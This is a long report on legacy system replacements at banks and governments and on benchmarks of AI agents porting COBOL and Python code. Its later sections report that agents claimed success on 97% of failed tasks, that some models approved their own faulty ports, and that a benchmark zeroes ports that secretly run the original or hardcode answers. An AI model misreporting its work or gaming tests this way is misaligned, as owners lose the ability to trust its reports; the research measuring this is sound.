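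Comparing old and new outputs would not have revealed a staff shortage, and parallel running might have made it worse by giving staff two systems to look after. A better check would have been to time the real teams handling a realistic number of seizures and inheritances on the new system before the switch. Moving customers in waves should also have helped, because Deutsche Bank could learn from the early ones. But by BaFin's account, the trouble began about six months before the last wave, and the bank still went ahead with that wave.

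### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its core system without a failure on TSB's scale. The project began in 2008, used software from the German company SAP, and took about five years. The bank moved one type of product at a time, starting with term deposits, which hold a customer's money for a fixed period. These were a sensible first choice because they have few transactions and customers do not use them for daily spending. The bank moved everyday accounts after the new system had been running for some time.

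The bank also controlled its old system and could keep it running for as long as the work took, whereas TSB rented its system. This caution was expensive, and the budget rose from A$580 million to more than A$1 billion.

IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, described a similar approach at another financial organisation. Computer Weekly reports that this organisation ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed what had gone wrong. It then opened the new system to the project team, other staff and selected groups of customers before everyone else. IBM sells this kind of work, and it wrote its report on TSB after only three days with the bank, according to a TSB note quoted in Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*. But the FCA's much longer investigation also found that TSB had tested too little under realistic conditions.

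### Small changes and large ones

One success and two failures are too few to show that gradual replacement is safer, but the FCA published broader evidence in 2021, drawn from about a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Firms that released small changes often had fewer failures than firms that combined them into large releases, and major changes were about twice as likely as routine ones to cause an incident. Firms with less legacy technology also had a higher success rate.

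These are correlations, and well-run firms may be better both at releasing small changes and at avoiding failures. An old system can force a firm into large releases because its parts are hard to change separately. Approval meetings may also be a weak safeguard. In the study, review committees approved more than 90% of major changes, and some had not rejected a single change all year. TSB's board had a 972-page memo when it approved the move.

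### What banks now give to agents

Banks have started to use AI to write down what the old system does, the part of this work that took TSB so long. Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, built a tool called DevGen.AI on OpenAI's models. It reads code in old languages and produces specifications in plain English, which the bank's programmers use to write the new version. This keeps a person between the old code and the new, unlike the translation method that American Express tested.

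Morgan Stanley said in June 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines of code since January and saved its developers 280,000 hours. That is one hour saved for every 32 lines, which is believable for code that nobody at the bank remembers. Both figures come from the company, and neither measures how many of the specifications were wrong. Accuracy is also harder to judge here than in a port, because a specification in English can't be run to compare its output with the old program's.

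## What went wrong when governments replaced payroll, benefit and tax systems?

Failed replacements of government systems often leave a detailed public record, because auditors, courts and inquiries can demand documents. Four of these failures fit only partly into three kinds of mistake. Canada's federal payroll and Queensland's health payroll lost behaviour that employees needed, though Canada's managers knew about many of the functions they left out. Michigan's unemployment system added decisions that nobody had properly tested, but Michigan also lost records. Birmingham City Council tried to keep its old ways of working in a product designed for other ones, but its worst problem was a basic function that did not work.

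### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The new system, Phoenix, was a commercial payroll product that IBM customised. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government expected to save about C$70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer pay advisors, who process pay and correct errors. It replaced about 1,200 advisor posts with 550 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

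Some of what the old system did depended on these advisors, who knew how to handle complicated requests. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, made little use of their experience. It did not show other departments a complete list of Phoenix's functions or let them approve it. Many advisors chose not to move to Miramichi, so much of the new centre's staff had to learn the job from scratch.

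The department did have its own list of 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. But IBM said in 2012 that the system would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, and the government had approved C$155 million. The executives running the project removed or postponed more than 100 important functions rather than ask for more money. One of these was processing retroactive pay, which the government owes, for example, to employees who have stood in for a manager.

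The auditors checked 111 of Phoenix's 984 functions and found that 30 were missing when departments began to use the system. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. About 65 of the 111, or 59%, were therefore present and had passed.

The department never tested Phoenix as a whole, and it did not finish the final tests by pay advisors. Four departments that took part in those tests told the auditors that the criteria for passing were unclear, so the testers had no dependable way to judge the results. A pilot with one department would have tried Phoenix in a real setting while the old system kept paying people. The executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. They kept to the timetable even though the defects were a good reason to delay.

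Less than two weeks before the launch, the consultancy Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner advised starting with a few departments whose pay was simple, and running the old and new systems in parallel. The executives launched Phoenix in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 without considering this advice, and in the other 67 on 21 April. Another firm, S.i. Systems, had concluded that Phoenix was ready, although its own review raised serious concerns. The executives had authority over these reviewers and had approved a list of interviewees that contained only project staff.

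Even a small comparison with the old payroll would probably have exposed the trouble. About 30% of employees had an error in their pay on 6 April 2016. If that rate had applied to 20 employees chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error among them would have been

1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

Some of those errors may have come from requests that staff had not yet processed, so the comparison would have needed real paperwork as well as copied pay records.

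Like Postbank, the department expected too much of its staff. It assumed that each advisor in Miramichi could handle 200 employees' files before Phoenix and 400 afterwards. By July 2015 it knew the real number was about 150, so the 460 advisors could manage only 69,000 of the 92,000 files they already had. The department then gave them another 92,000, so even a perfect port of the old payroll program would have left them with a backlog.

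A year after Phoenix launched, the share of employees with an error in their pay had risen to 51%. By June 2017, outstanding overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million, and more than 494,500 pay requests were waiting. The government has since spent billions of dollars on Phoenix and chosen Dayforce, another commercial payroll product, to replace it.

### Queensland Health's payroll

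In 2002 the Australian state of Queensland started to centralise services such as payroll. Richard Chesterman, a retired judge, explained in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* (2013) that every department was supposed to follow the same business rules so that they could all use the same programs, which would reduce costs.

Hospital pay is hard to simplify in this way. Queensland Health employed about 80,000 people under a complex set of awards, the legal instruments that set pay and conditions for particular jobs in Australia. If a nurse's night shift starts on Saturday and ends on Sunday, the two days may carry different rates, the nurse may be due an allowance, and a late roster change may alter all of these after the payroll has run. Someone has to identify every such combination before building a new program, because the program has to handle them all.

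Queensland's Auditor-General concluded in June 2010 that the difficulties with Queensland Health's payroll project came from very poor definition of its scope at the start and poor governance throughout, according to Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster*. In Phoenix, by contrast, the department wrote a list and then cut it. If nobody has settled the scope, a tester who finds that the program ignores an allowance cannot tell whether the supplier forgot it or never agreed to include it.

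The testers still found many faults. The Queensland Government (2013) said that the payroll had 2,422 known defects when it went live on 14 March 2010. That figure comes from a minister whose party had since replaced the government responsible, but Chesterman also judged the system deficient and described problems that users had found in tests before the launch. Bright Law's *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* quotes his conclusion that the system went live about two and a half years later than the contract required.

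Some Queensland Health employees went without pay for weeks, and others were overpaid. The minister said that nurses and other health workers had to rely on charity. Most of the cost was for people doing by hand what the software should have done. The *Queensland Health Payroll System Failure Report* (2013) puts the cost of this extra manual processing at A$1.2 billion over eight years, or nearly A$1,900 a year for each employee.

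Western Australia tried to centralise the same kinds of services, with little more success than Queensland. Its economic regulator reported in 2011 that the state had spent A$401 million for minimal savings, and that no Australian government had yet fully succeeded with such a project. The regulator assessed shared services in general, not payroll software, but its findings suggest that Queensland's trouble began with the plan for uniform rules, before IBM wrote any code.

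### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what employers said they had paid, and it could decide without human help that a claimant had committed fraud.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how this worked. When the two records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. MiDAS could not determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone, but it recorded deliberate fraud if no answer came in time. It did the same if the claimant chose certain answers, even if they added that any false statement was unintentional. MiDAS then demanded repayment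 and a penalty. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collection, which could include taking tax refunds and part of the claimant's wages.

Many of the disagreements came from a formula called income spreading, which *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* describes. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. The worker truthfully reports no earnings in those weeks. The formula divides $6,500 by 13 and assigns $500 to every week, so the report looks false. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that this kind of averaging led to 72% of the fraud findings it reversed in one part of a later review (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

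The agency's previous practice had included safeguards that MiDAS lacked. The old questionnaire gave claimants facts about the allegation and warned them that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. The new one did neither. The agency's examiners had also been reluctant to find fraud, because they thought it too harsh on claimants. CSG, a consultancy that advised the agency, wanted to reverse this culture, but a reluctant examiner may check one more record before imposing a large penalty. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. The agency automated the decisions anyway, which removed the people who might have noticed a mistake. Britain's state pension went wrong for a different reason, because it relied on people to remember a legal duty.

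MiDAS mostly followed the rules the agency gave it. A supplier, FAST Enterprises, wrote the code, but the agency alone controlled the decision rules. In a second ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted the agency's former director as saying that the system "did what we thought it was to do". An agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his superiors had ignored him. In November 2015 the US Department of Labor formally found that the automated decisions broke federal regulations. A test of MiDAS against its specification would therefore have passed many of the decisions that harmed people.

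But MiDAS lost behaviour too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which carries a *Detroit Free Press* investigation, reports that records went missing or became unreadable in the move from the mainframe. One landscaping worker had correctly reported that he quit his job, and the old system had denied him benefit for that reason, but MiDAS still accused him of fraud. Claimants' faxes went into a separate document store that MiDAS could not read. This made the rule about silence much worse, because claimants who replied in time could look as if they had not. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that the transfer had gone wrong.

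The most widely quoted error rate is 93%. It comes from the agency's first review, which reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives fuller figures for the cases in which nobody had appealed:

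| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money that was not due but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than at determining why they happened. The investigators' 44% also suggests that adding a person may not make an automated system safe. Staff could use the same decision rules as the computer, and some probably just repeated most of its reasoning. However, the two groups contained different cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped.

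An auditor who checked ten random computer decisions against the law would have found eight or nine wrong, but one who checked them against the agency's own rules might have approved all ten. Appeals gave the agency an independent check, and judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). Some judges were blaming MiDAS by the spring of 2014, but the agency did not switch off the automatic decisions until August 2015.

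By then the agency had demanded large sums from people. It told Patti Jo Cahoo to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380, four times as much. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes a demand for $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested before the deadline. The agency took his tax refund six months later, then reviewed his evidence, declared its findings void and returned the money.

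The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a further $20 million to settle Bauserman's case. About 3,000 people share that money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), or about $6,700 each on average before any legal fees. In federal court, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from claims by Cahoo and three others, because the agency had given each claimant notices and a chance to appeal before it took any money. The judges did not decide whether those notices were adequate.

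### Birmingham's Oracle system

Birmingham City Council moved its finance and personnel work to Oracle Fusion, a commercial product, in April 2022. The council had first planned to change its processes to suit the software but later decided to customise the software instead, according to Room151, a publication on local government finance.

Customising a standard product can preserve practices that nobody needs, just as a bug-for-bug port can. Each customisation also needs its own specification and tests, because the supplier has tested only the standard product. Customising makes later upgrades harder too, as the Auditor General of Canada observed about Phoenix.

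The most damaging fault was in bank reconciliation, which matches money in the bank with the bills it pays. If a household pays £120 of council tax, the system should find the household's account and reduce the debt by £120. If the match fails, the council has the money but its records still show the household owing it. Room151 reported that staff had to allocate a significant number of transactions by hand. An insider quoted in Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation* said the council had no direct debits for collecting cash and no bank reconciliation, and could not produce its year-end accounts.

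The Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, describes a backlog of tens of thousands of transaction errors and says that the council could not collect overdue taxes effectively. Birmingham, like Phoenix, therefore went live without an essential function. Customisation may have caused the reconciliation fault or made it harder to fix, but it does not explain why the council went ahead with the launch.

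Birmingham City Council's external auditors, Grant Thornton, blamed governance and a failure to understand the risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Auditor*. Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council* reports that they found officers either thought bad news was unwelcome or felt uncomfortable passing it on. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* adds that the council had multiple warnings before the Oracle system went live.

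The budget was about £19 million. Estimates of the cost vary, probably because they cover different periods and items. The Audit Reform Lab puts it at £131 million, while Computing puts it at £171 million and reports that the final bill could reach £200 million. Grant Thornton says the system will cost at least £90 million more than planned.

In September 2023 the council issued a section 114 notice, a formal declaration that it could not balance its budget. Its leaders first blamed the cost of equal pay claims. Brackley and Leaver (2024) argue in *Value for money and accountability* that this explanation drew attention away from Oracle and from years of pressure on services. Grant Thornton (2024) called their report inaccurate and misleading about the firm's role as auditor, but in its later investigation it also treats the Oracle project as a serious failure. Brock (2026) reported in *Councillor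 slams ‘lack of respect’ over delay* that in March 2026, almost four years after the launch, the council delayed reinstalling the system.

### What a comparison with the old system would have caught

Differential testing and parallel running would have helped with some of these faults, and been almost useless for others:

| Fault | What a comparison with the old system would show | A better or cheaper check |
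|---|---|---|
| Phoenix could not process retroactive pay | A different payment, if the sample included such a request | Read the project's own list of cut functions |
| Miramichi had too few advisors | Nothing | Time advisors on real requests |
| Queensland paid staff the wrong amounts | A different payment for each employee affected | Fix the known defects first |
| MiDAS treated silence as fraud | A rise in fraud findings, but not which ones were right | Ask a lawyer to review a sample |
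| MiDAS could not read old records | Missing or damaged records | Count and compare the records after the transfer |
| Birmingham could not match payments to bills | Fewer matched payments | Process one day's bank statement |

In Canada, Queensland and Birmingham, the people in charge had evidence of serious faults before launch and decided to go ahead anyway. An agent that wrote a thousand more tests overnight would have found more faults, but it would not have changed that decision unless a failed test could stop the launch.

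### Social Security and the Individual Master File

The United States still has two larger replacements to finish. The Social Security Administration pays more than 70 million people, and its inspector general counted more than 60 million lines of COBOL in its systems in 2016. In 2017 the agency planned a five-year modernisation. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, wanted to move the agency off COBOL within months, and that the team would probably need generative AI to translate the code.

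AI could make the translation much faster, but testing at this scale is hard. If the new programs matched the old ones on a million randomly chosen monthly payments, the agency could still, by the rule of three, be sending up to about 210 wrong payments a month. The sample could also miss faults in handling rare events, such as a change of payment after a spouse's death.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has been trying since about 2000 to replace its Individual Master File, the 1960s system that holds individual taxpayers' accounts. It once aimed to finish by 2030. GAO reported in January 2023 that the IRS had suspended two projects essential to the replacement and no longer had a completion date. In March 2025 the IRS paused its modernisation spending again, this time to reconsider it in light of AI.

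The Canadian auditors described parallel running, in which the old and new systems operate side by side, as recognised practice for replacing old software. For a tax system, it would have to last at least a year to include every filing deadline, however quickly an agent had translated the code. Rerunning old returns with the system date set back would take less time and could cover several years of tax law. But it would test only the calculations, and Phoenix failed partly because its staff could not keep up with the work.

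## How often do AI agents change behaviour when they port code?

In one evaluation from October 2026, an AI model ported COBOL applications with no difference that the tests could detect in 97.9% of its attempts. In another from the same month, only one model had completely reproduced any modern program. These results are compatible because the evaluations used different programs and scoring rules. An owner has to know what a score measures before using it to predict how often ports will change a program's behaviour.

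### OpenAI's COBOL evaluation

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published on 19 October 2026, introduces two evaluations for languages that models have seen little of, such as COBOL and Fortran. In the migration evaluation, the model must rewrite a COBOL application in C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust without changing what it does. Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*, quotes the scoring rule, under which OpenAI runs hidden tests and requires the port's observable outputs to match the original's byte for byte. A migration counts as a success only if it passes every test.

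Under this rule, a port that wrote `7` where the old program wrote `00007` would fail, even if it calculated every payment correctly. The model never sees the tests, so it cannot keep adjusting its port until they pass. The score is therefore better evidence of how a port will behave on new cases than the perfect match Ferenczi and colleagues reached with the Locksmith Loop, which repaired the translation after each mismatch.

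GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed 13.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much it reasons before answering, and 2.1% of the time with more reasoning. An owner who limits reasoning could therefore get about six times as many faulty programs.

In OpenAI's other evaluation, MultiLangBench, a model must build a database engine compatible with SQLite, a widely used database, in each of 20 programming languages. GPT-6 Astra averaged 87.4%, compared with 26.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In COBOL, the score rose from 10.9% to 72.1%. The task measures how well a model writes new software, so it matters most to an owner who wants to keep a COBOL system and have an agent add to it.

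### Vals AI's Code Migration

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) compares 79 models on porting 40 programs. Thirty are open-source command-line tools written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++. Each model ports every tool into the other four languages, which makes 120 ports per model. The other ten are COBOL programs, which the models port to Java. Some of these are open source, and Vals AI built the rest to resemble business systems, with batch jobs, terminal screens and stored data.

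The model works offline with the source program and written instructions. Vals AI then runs hidden tests on the port, roughly 100 to 400 for each command-line tool. A separate checker gives a score of zero to any port that secretly runs the original program or has the expected answers written into it.

The main score is the average share of tests a port passes. On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.12% at $6.51 per task, about a seventh of Claude Sonnet 5.5's cost. These results are from version 1.0. Vals AI has since replaced it with version 1.1, which has revised tests and a different agent harness (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands), so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

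An average can hide how few ports are complete. Vals AI also counts how many of the 120 command-line ports pass a given share of their tests:

| Result on the command-line tools | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 67.5% | 60.1% |
| Ports that pass at least half their tests | 89 | 73 |
| Ports that pass at least 65% | 78 | 64 |
| Ports that pass every test | 0 | 6 |

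Astra has a better average than Fable 5, but under OpenAI's all-or-nothing rule Astra would score zero and Fable 5 would score 5%. Vals AI says Fable 5 is the only model to have completed any of these ports. Its analysis still names Astra as the overall leader, so it may predate the two highest entries.

The COBOL results look quite different once they are separate from the rest. The 30 command-line tools carry three times the weight of the ten COBOL programs in the overall score, so

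COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × command-line score.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5 this gives 4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8 ≈ 70%. Fourteen of the top 20 models come out at 70%, to within rounding, and none of the 79 does better. Models of such different strength are unlikely to tie by chance. The most likely explanation is that each passes every test on seven of the COBOL programs and none on the other three, perhaps because something in those three tasks prevents every model from passing. If so, many models can fully reproduce a small set of COBOL programs but almost never complete a modern command-line tool, which would fit OpenAI's high score.

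### Legacy-Bench

An earlier evaluation, *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), gave much worse results. It tested 12 combinations of model and agent in April 2026 and found pass rates from 16.9% to 42.5%. The same models scored above 70% on two well-known tests of modern programming. Tchourakov and colleagues work for Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, and they report that Droid did better than the model makers' own agents.

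Legacy-Bench contains hundreds of tasks, 46% of them in COBOL and 32% in Java 7. The rest use BASIC, Fortran, assembly language and C89, an early standard for C. The tasks involve porting code, fixing bugs or writing new code. Agents succeeded about twice as often at fixing bugs as at writing new code, and about twice as often at writing new code as at porting. Ports from COBOL to Java, Rust or C++ rarely worked, but agents did reasonably well at porting Fortran to C++.

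The failures were often close to correct. In one payroll task, the agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made the totals wrong too, but the program still passed 24 of its 29 tests. Other agents implemented the common cases but missed rare ones. For example, one program recognised only five of the seven special codes it should have. Some agents got the logic right but wrote a field one byte short or printed a register's name as `0` where the format required `Q0`.

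In 97% of failures, the agent believed that it had solved the task. To see how little its belief is worth, take the best pass rate, 42.5%, and suppose that the agent also declares success every time it really succeeds. The share of its declarations that are true is then

0.425 / (0.425 + 0.97 × 0.575) ≈ 43%.

An owner would have learned almost nothing from the agent's claim of success. Tchourakov and colleagues think poor feedback explains much of the trouble with COBOL. A failing Java program usually shows where it stopped, whereas a COBOL program with the wrong field definition can run to the end and produce a plausible report.

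These results are for models available in April 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, with 42.5% overall and 34.8% on COBOL. Newer models would probably score much higher, since OpenAI's results for writing COBOL rose more than sixfold between two later models. The range of mistakes is likely to change more slowly than the pass rates.

### Why the figures differ

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | What counts | Best score |
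|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Port COBOL applications to one of five languages | Ports that match on every hidden test | 97.9% |
| Vals AI v1.0, October 2026 | Port 30 modern tools and ten COBOL programs | Average share of hidden tests passed | 69.8% |
| Legacy-Bench, April 2026 | Repair, write or port code in six old languages | Tasks that pass their hidden tests | 42.5% |

Within one evaluation, the scoring rule can greatly change the result. The payroll program with the wrong deduction, which passes 24 of 29 tests, would score 83% under Vals AI's rule and zero under OpenAI's. But scoring rules cannot explain why OpenAI's figure is the highest, because its rule is at least as strict as the others. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9% under OpenAI's rule and 65.1% under Vals AI's more generous one. Differences in the programs and tests must account for most of that gap, though the model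 may also have had different tools or a different reasoning effort.

Size is one way in which programs differ. A longer program has more places for a mistake, and all of them have to be right. If mistakes fall evenly across the code, a model that ports 97.9% of programs of one length correctly will succeed on programs ten times as long only

0.979¹⁰ ≈ 81%

of the time. At the low-effort rate of 86.6%, the figure falls to 24%. Real mistakes cluster in difficult code, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why an owner should compare the length of the test programs with the length of its own before relying on a headline score.

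Tests differ in their inputs, and damaged records like those in Entin and colleagues' experiment make a harder test than clean ones. Tests also differ in how strictly they compare formats. A program can fail both OpenAI's tests and Legacy-Bench over a single byte.

The way researchers extract code from a model's answer can change its score. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, small enough to run on an organisation's own machines, on 67,071 translations. The models often surrounded their code with explanations, despite instructions not to, and explanations don't compile. A better extraction method changed the measured accuracy by about 53% on average in relative terms, which could turn a score of 30% into 46% without any change in the model. The problem is less serious for agents that save their code to files and run it themselves, as in Vals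 AI's tasks.

### A system of 5,000 programs

In OpenAI's evaluation, an agent ported COBOL programs with a 97.9% success rate. At that rate, a bank that ported 5,000 similar programs would end up with about 105 faulty ports. With the agent at low reasoning effort, it would end up with about 670.

The chance that all 5,000 are right is close to zero if the faults are independent. For an even chance of a perfect system, the agent could afford only about one failure in 7,200 programs. The bank may not need perfection on the first day, but its programs depend on one another. If the nightly run passes data through 50 of them in turn, the chance that every one is right is

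0.979⁵⁰ ≈ 35%.

However, an agent's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misunderstands how COBOL truncates a number to fit a field, the same fault may appear in dozens of ports. The expected total is still 105, but the bank might be able to fix many of the mistakes at once. A shared fault can also do more damage, because the programs that might have exposed it by producing different results could all contain it.

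Finding the 105 faulty ports is the harder problem. OpenAI knew which ports had failed because it already had tests for every program, but many owners have few tests. When American Express planted faults in one translated program, its tests caught 47.6% of them. If the bank's tests caught the same share of the faulty ports, 55 would still go live. Some of the other 4,895 may also be faulty, since an evaluation counts a port as a success when none of its tests shows a difference.

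The number of faulty programs is also a poor measure of harm, because one port might drop a trailing space from a report nobody reads while another changes how interest is rounded on a million accounts. The bank would do better to rank programs by how much money and how many people depend on them, and test the highest-ranked ones most thoroughly.

### Do agents copy bugs or repair them?

OpenAI and Vals AI both reward a model for reproducing the old program, including its mistakes. A port that repairs a bug loses marks if a test exercises that bug. A score of 97.9% therefore implies that a model told to preserve behaviour usually does so on the cases tested. But an owner without a specification needs to know how many of those cases involved a mistake, which the score alone doesn't measure.

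The closest evidence comes from research on program repair. *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (Luo, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes LANTERN, a tool built around the finding that models repair some languages better than others. When a direct repair fails, LANTERN translates the faulty program into another language, tries to fix it there and translates it back. The paper's benchmark has 5,068 bugs in 11 languages, with tests that supply the right answers. A leading model could fix 89% of the Python bugs within ten attempts, but only 66% of the Rust bugs.

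Of 4,318 programs that gave wrong answers, 3,881 (90%) reportedly still gave wrong answers after translation, before anyone tried to fix them. This suggests that translation alone seldom fixes a faulty program.

The share of bugs that were copied unchanged could be lower than 90%, because a port counts as wrong whether it has the original bug or a different one. If the right answer is 10 and the old program gives 9, a port that gives 9 has copied the bug, while one that gives 8 has a new bug. So at most 3,881 ports copied the original bug. At most, the remaining 437 corrected it completely, since some of those may have crashed, run out of time or failed to compile.

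The choice of programs may also have raised the figure. LANTERN normally translates a program only after the model has failed to repair it. If the 4,318 programs came from that group, the model had already tried and failed to fix their bugs, so it was unlikely to fix them by accident while translating. A forgotten word in a line of COBOL might be easier to notice. These programs also had known right answers, so they were certainly wrong, whereas the savings program's 7p might be a mistake or a policy.

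Sometimes the new language changes the behaviour without any decision by the agent. In Dasu and colleagues' work, the Rust version returned in full the names that the C original had cut short. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a C++ program handled a collection unsafely while looping over it. Rust's compiler rejects such code, so the model had to change the program's logic. Both changes were improvements, but an owner would still want to know about them.

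Researchers could test this more directly by planting known mistakes in working COBOL programs, asking agents to port them, and running each original and its port on the same inputs. They could then count how many mistakes the agents copied, repaired or replaced with others. They could also vary the instructions, since an agent told to "modernise" a program may be more likely to correct mistakes than one told to match its output byte for byte.

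### Large ports in practice

Organisations are already using agents on programs much larger than a typical test task. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents ported 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a team could read carefully, so most of the confidence in the port had to come from tests. The report concludes that one person with agents can now port a big project if its tests are good.

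Few legacy systems meet that condition. The nearest example is a European energy operator's underground reservoir simulator, which had neither a test suite nor central documentation. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes how the company, which sells AI models, ported the simulator's 40,000 lines from Fortran 77 to C++. The team built a harness to compare the numerical results of the old and new versions, and had agents document the code before translating it. People reviewed the agents' work throughout.

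Close numerical agreement is a sensible standard for a simulator, whose results are approximations anyway, but a bank's payments have to match to the penny. In 2026, the Ladybird browser project ported its JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs in web pages, and required identical output from the old and new code. JavaScript also has a published standard, so the programmers could have looked up which version was right if the two had differed.

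A successful port may still contain faults that the new language cannot prevent. Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for the Rust tools that Ubuntu adopted, none of them for the memory errors that Rust is designed to stop. This count is not evidence about agents, but the same limit applies when an agent ports a program to Rust. The compiler will catch many unsafe uses of memory, but not, for example, a wrong rule for calculating interest.

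Field reports cannot give a failure rate, because a company that abandons a port has little reason to publish an account of it. They may also over-represent the kinds of program that agents handle best. Cognition (2026), another seller of coding agents, estimated in April that batch jobs such as overnight settlement make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. An agent can keep revising its port of a batch job until it produces the original's output from the same input. A live system that serves customers all day doesn't provide clean pairs of inputs and outputs to test against, because each reply also depends on a database that other transactions keep changing.

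Legacy-Bench only approximates the mainframe software that processes live transactions, and Cognition judged that agents could not yet migrate such systems by themselves. Models have improved considerably since April, and Vals AI's COBOL tasks include terminal screens and stored data. But a port that matches the original perfectly for one user at a time may still go wrong when two customers try to spend from the same account at once.

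## Can an agent check its own port?

Agents are poor judges of their own success, so asking the agent that wrote a port whether the behaviour has changed is the easiest check but an unreliable one. On Legacy-Bench, agents believed they had solved the task in 97% of the cases they failed. A useful check has to be able to fail where the agent went wrong, and it probably won't if it rests on the same misunderstanding as the port.

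### Porting Python 2 to Python 3

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, tested self-review on 60 short Python 2 functions. A third contained semantic traps, meaning code that still runs in Python 3 but can give a different result. Another third used old commands with an obvious modern replacement. The rest were controls that needed no real change, such as a function that adds two numbers. Eleven models ported each function to Python 3 under three differently worded instructions, producing 1,980 ports.

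Division was the most common trap. Python 2 drops the fraction when it divides one positive whole number by another, while Python 3 keeps it:

| Expression | Python 2 | Python 3 | Which comparison finds the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5 / 2` | `2` | `2.5` | Any |
| `4 / 2` | `2` | `2.0` | Only one that checks the type as well as the value |
| `5 // 2` | `2` | `2` | None, because the results are identical |

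If the savings program were in Python 2 and worked in whole pence, it would calculate `140000 / 18250` and pay 7p. The same line in Python 3 gives about 7.67, which a later step might round to 8p, so the correct port replaces `/` with `//`.

Reddy and colleagues counted a result as preserved only if both its value and its type matched. This strictness is reasonable because writing `2.0` to a file instead of `2` produces different text, and `2.0` can't be used as a list index in Python. A looser comparison would have lowered the measured drift on the trap functions from 39.7% to about 26.7%.

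The strict rate on the controls was 7.0%, or 46 faults, 40 of which came from two models. Numeric traps caused drift in 57% of attempts. A more careful instruction, which mentioned that other programs relied on the function, led to more drift overall (about 32%) than a plain request to preserve behaviour (about 19%).

The researchers then showed each model the old function and its own port, without telling it who had written the port, and asked whether the behaviour was the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 trap ports that had drifted, or 31.7%. The approvals came from only five of the 11 models:

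| Models | Drifted ports | Approved by the model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 25 | 25 (100%) |
| Two models | 57 | 45 (79%) |
| Two models | 57 | 13 (23%) |
| Six models | 123 | 0 |

The model that approved everything sometimes described the fault correctly. In one case it wrote that division drops the fraction in Python 2 and keeps it in Python 3, but still concluded that the port behaved the same because it used the same symbol. A score of zero doesn't prove good judgement either, since a model that rejected every port would also approve no faulty ones.

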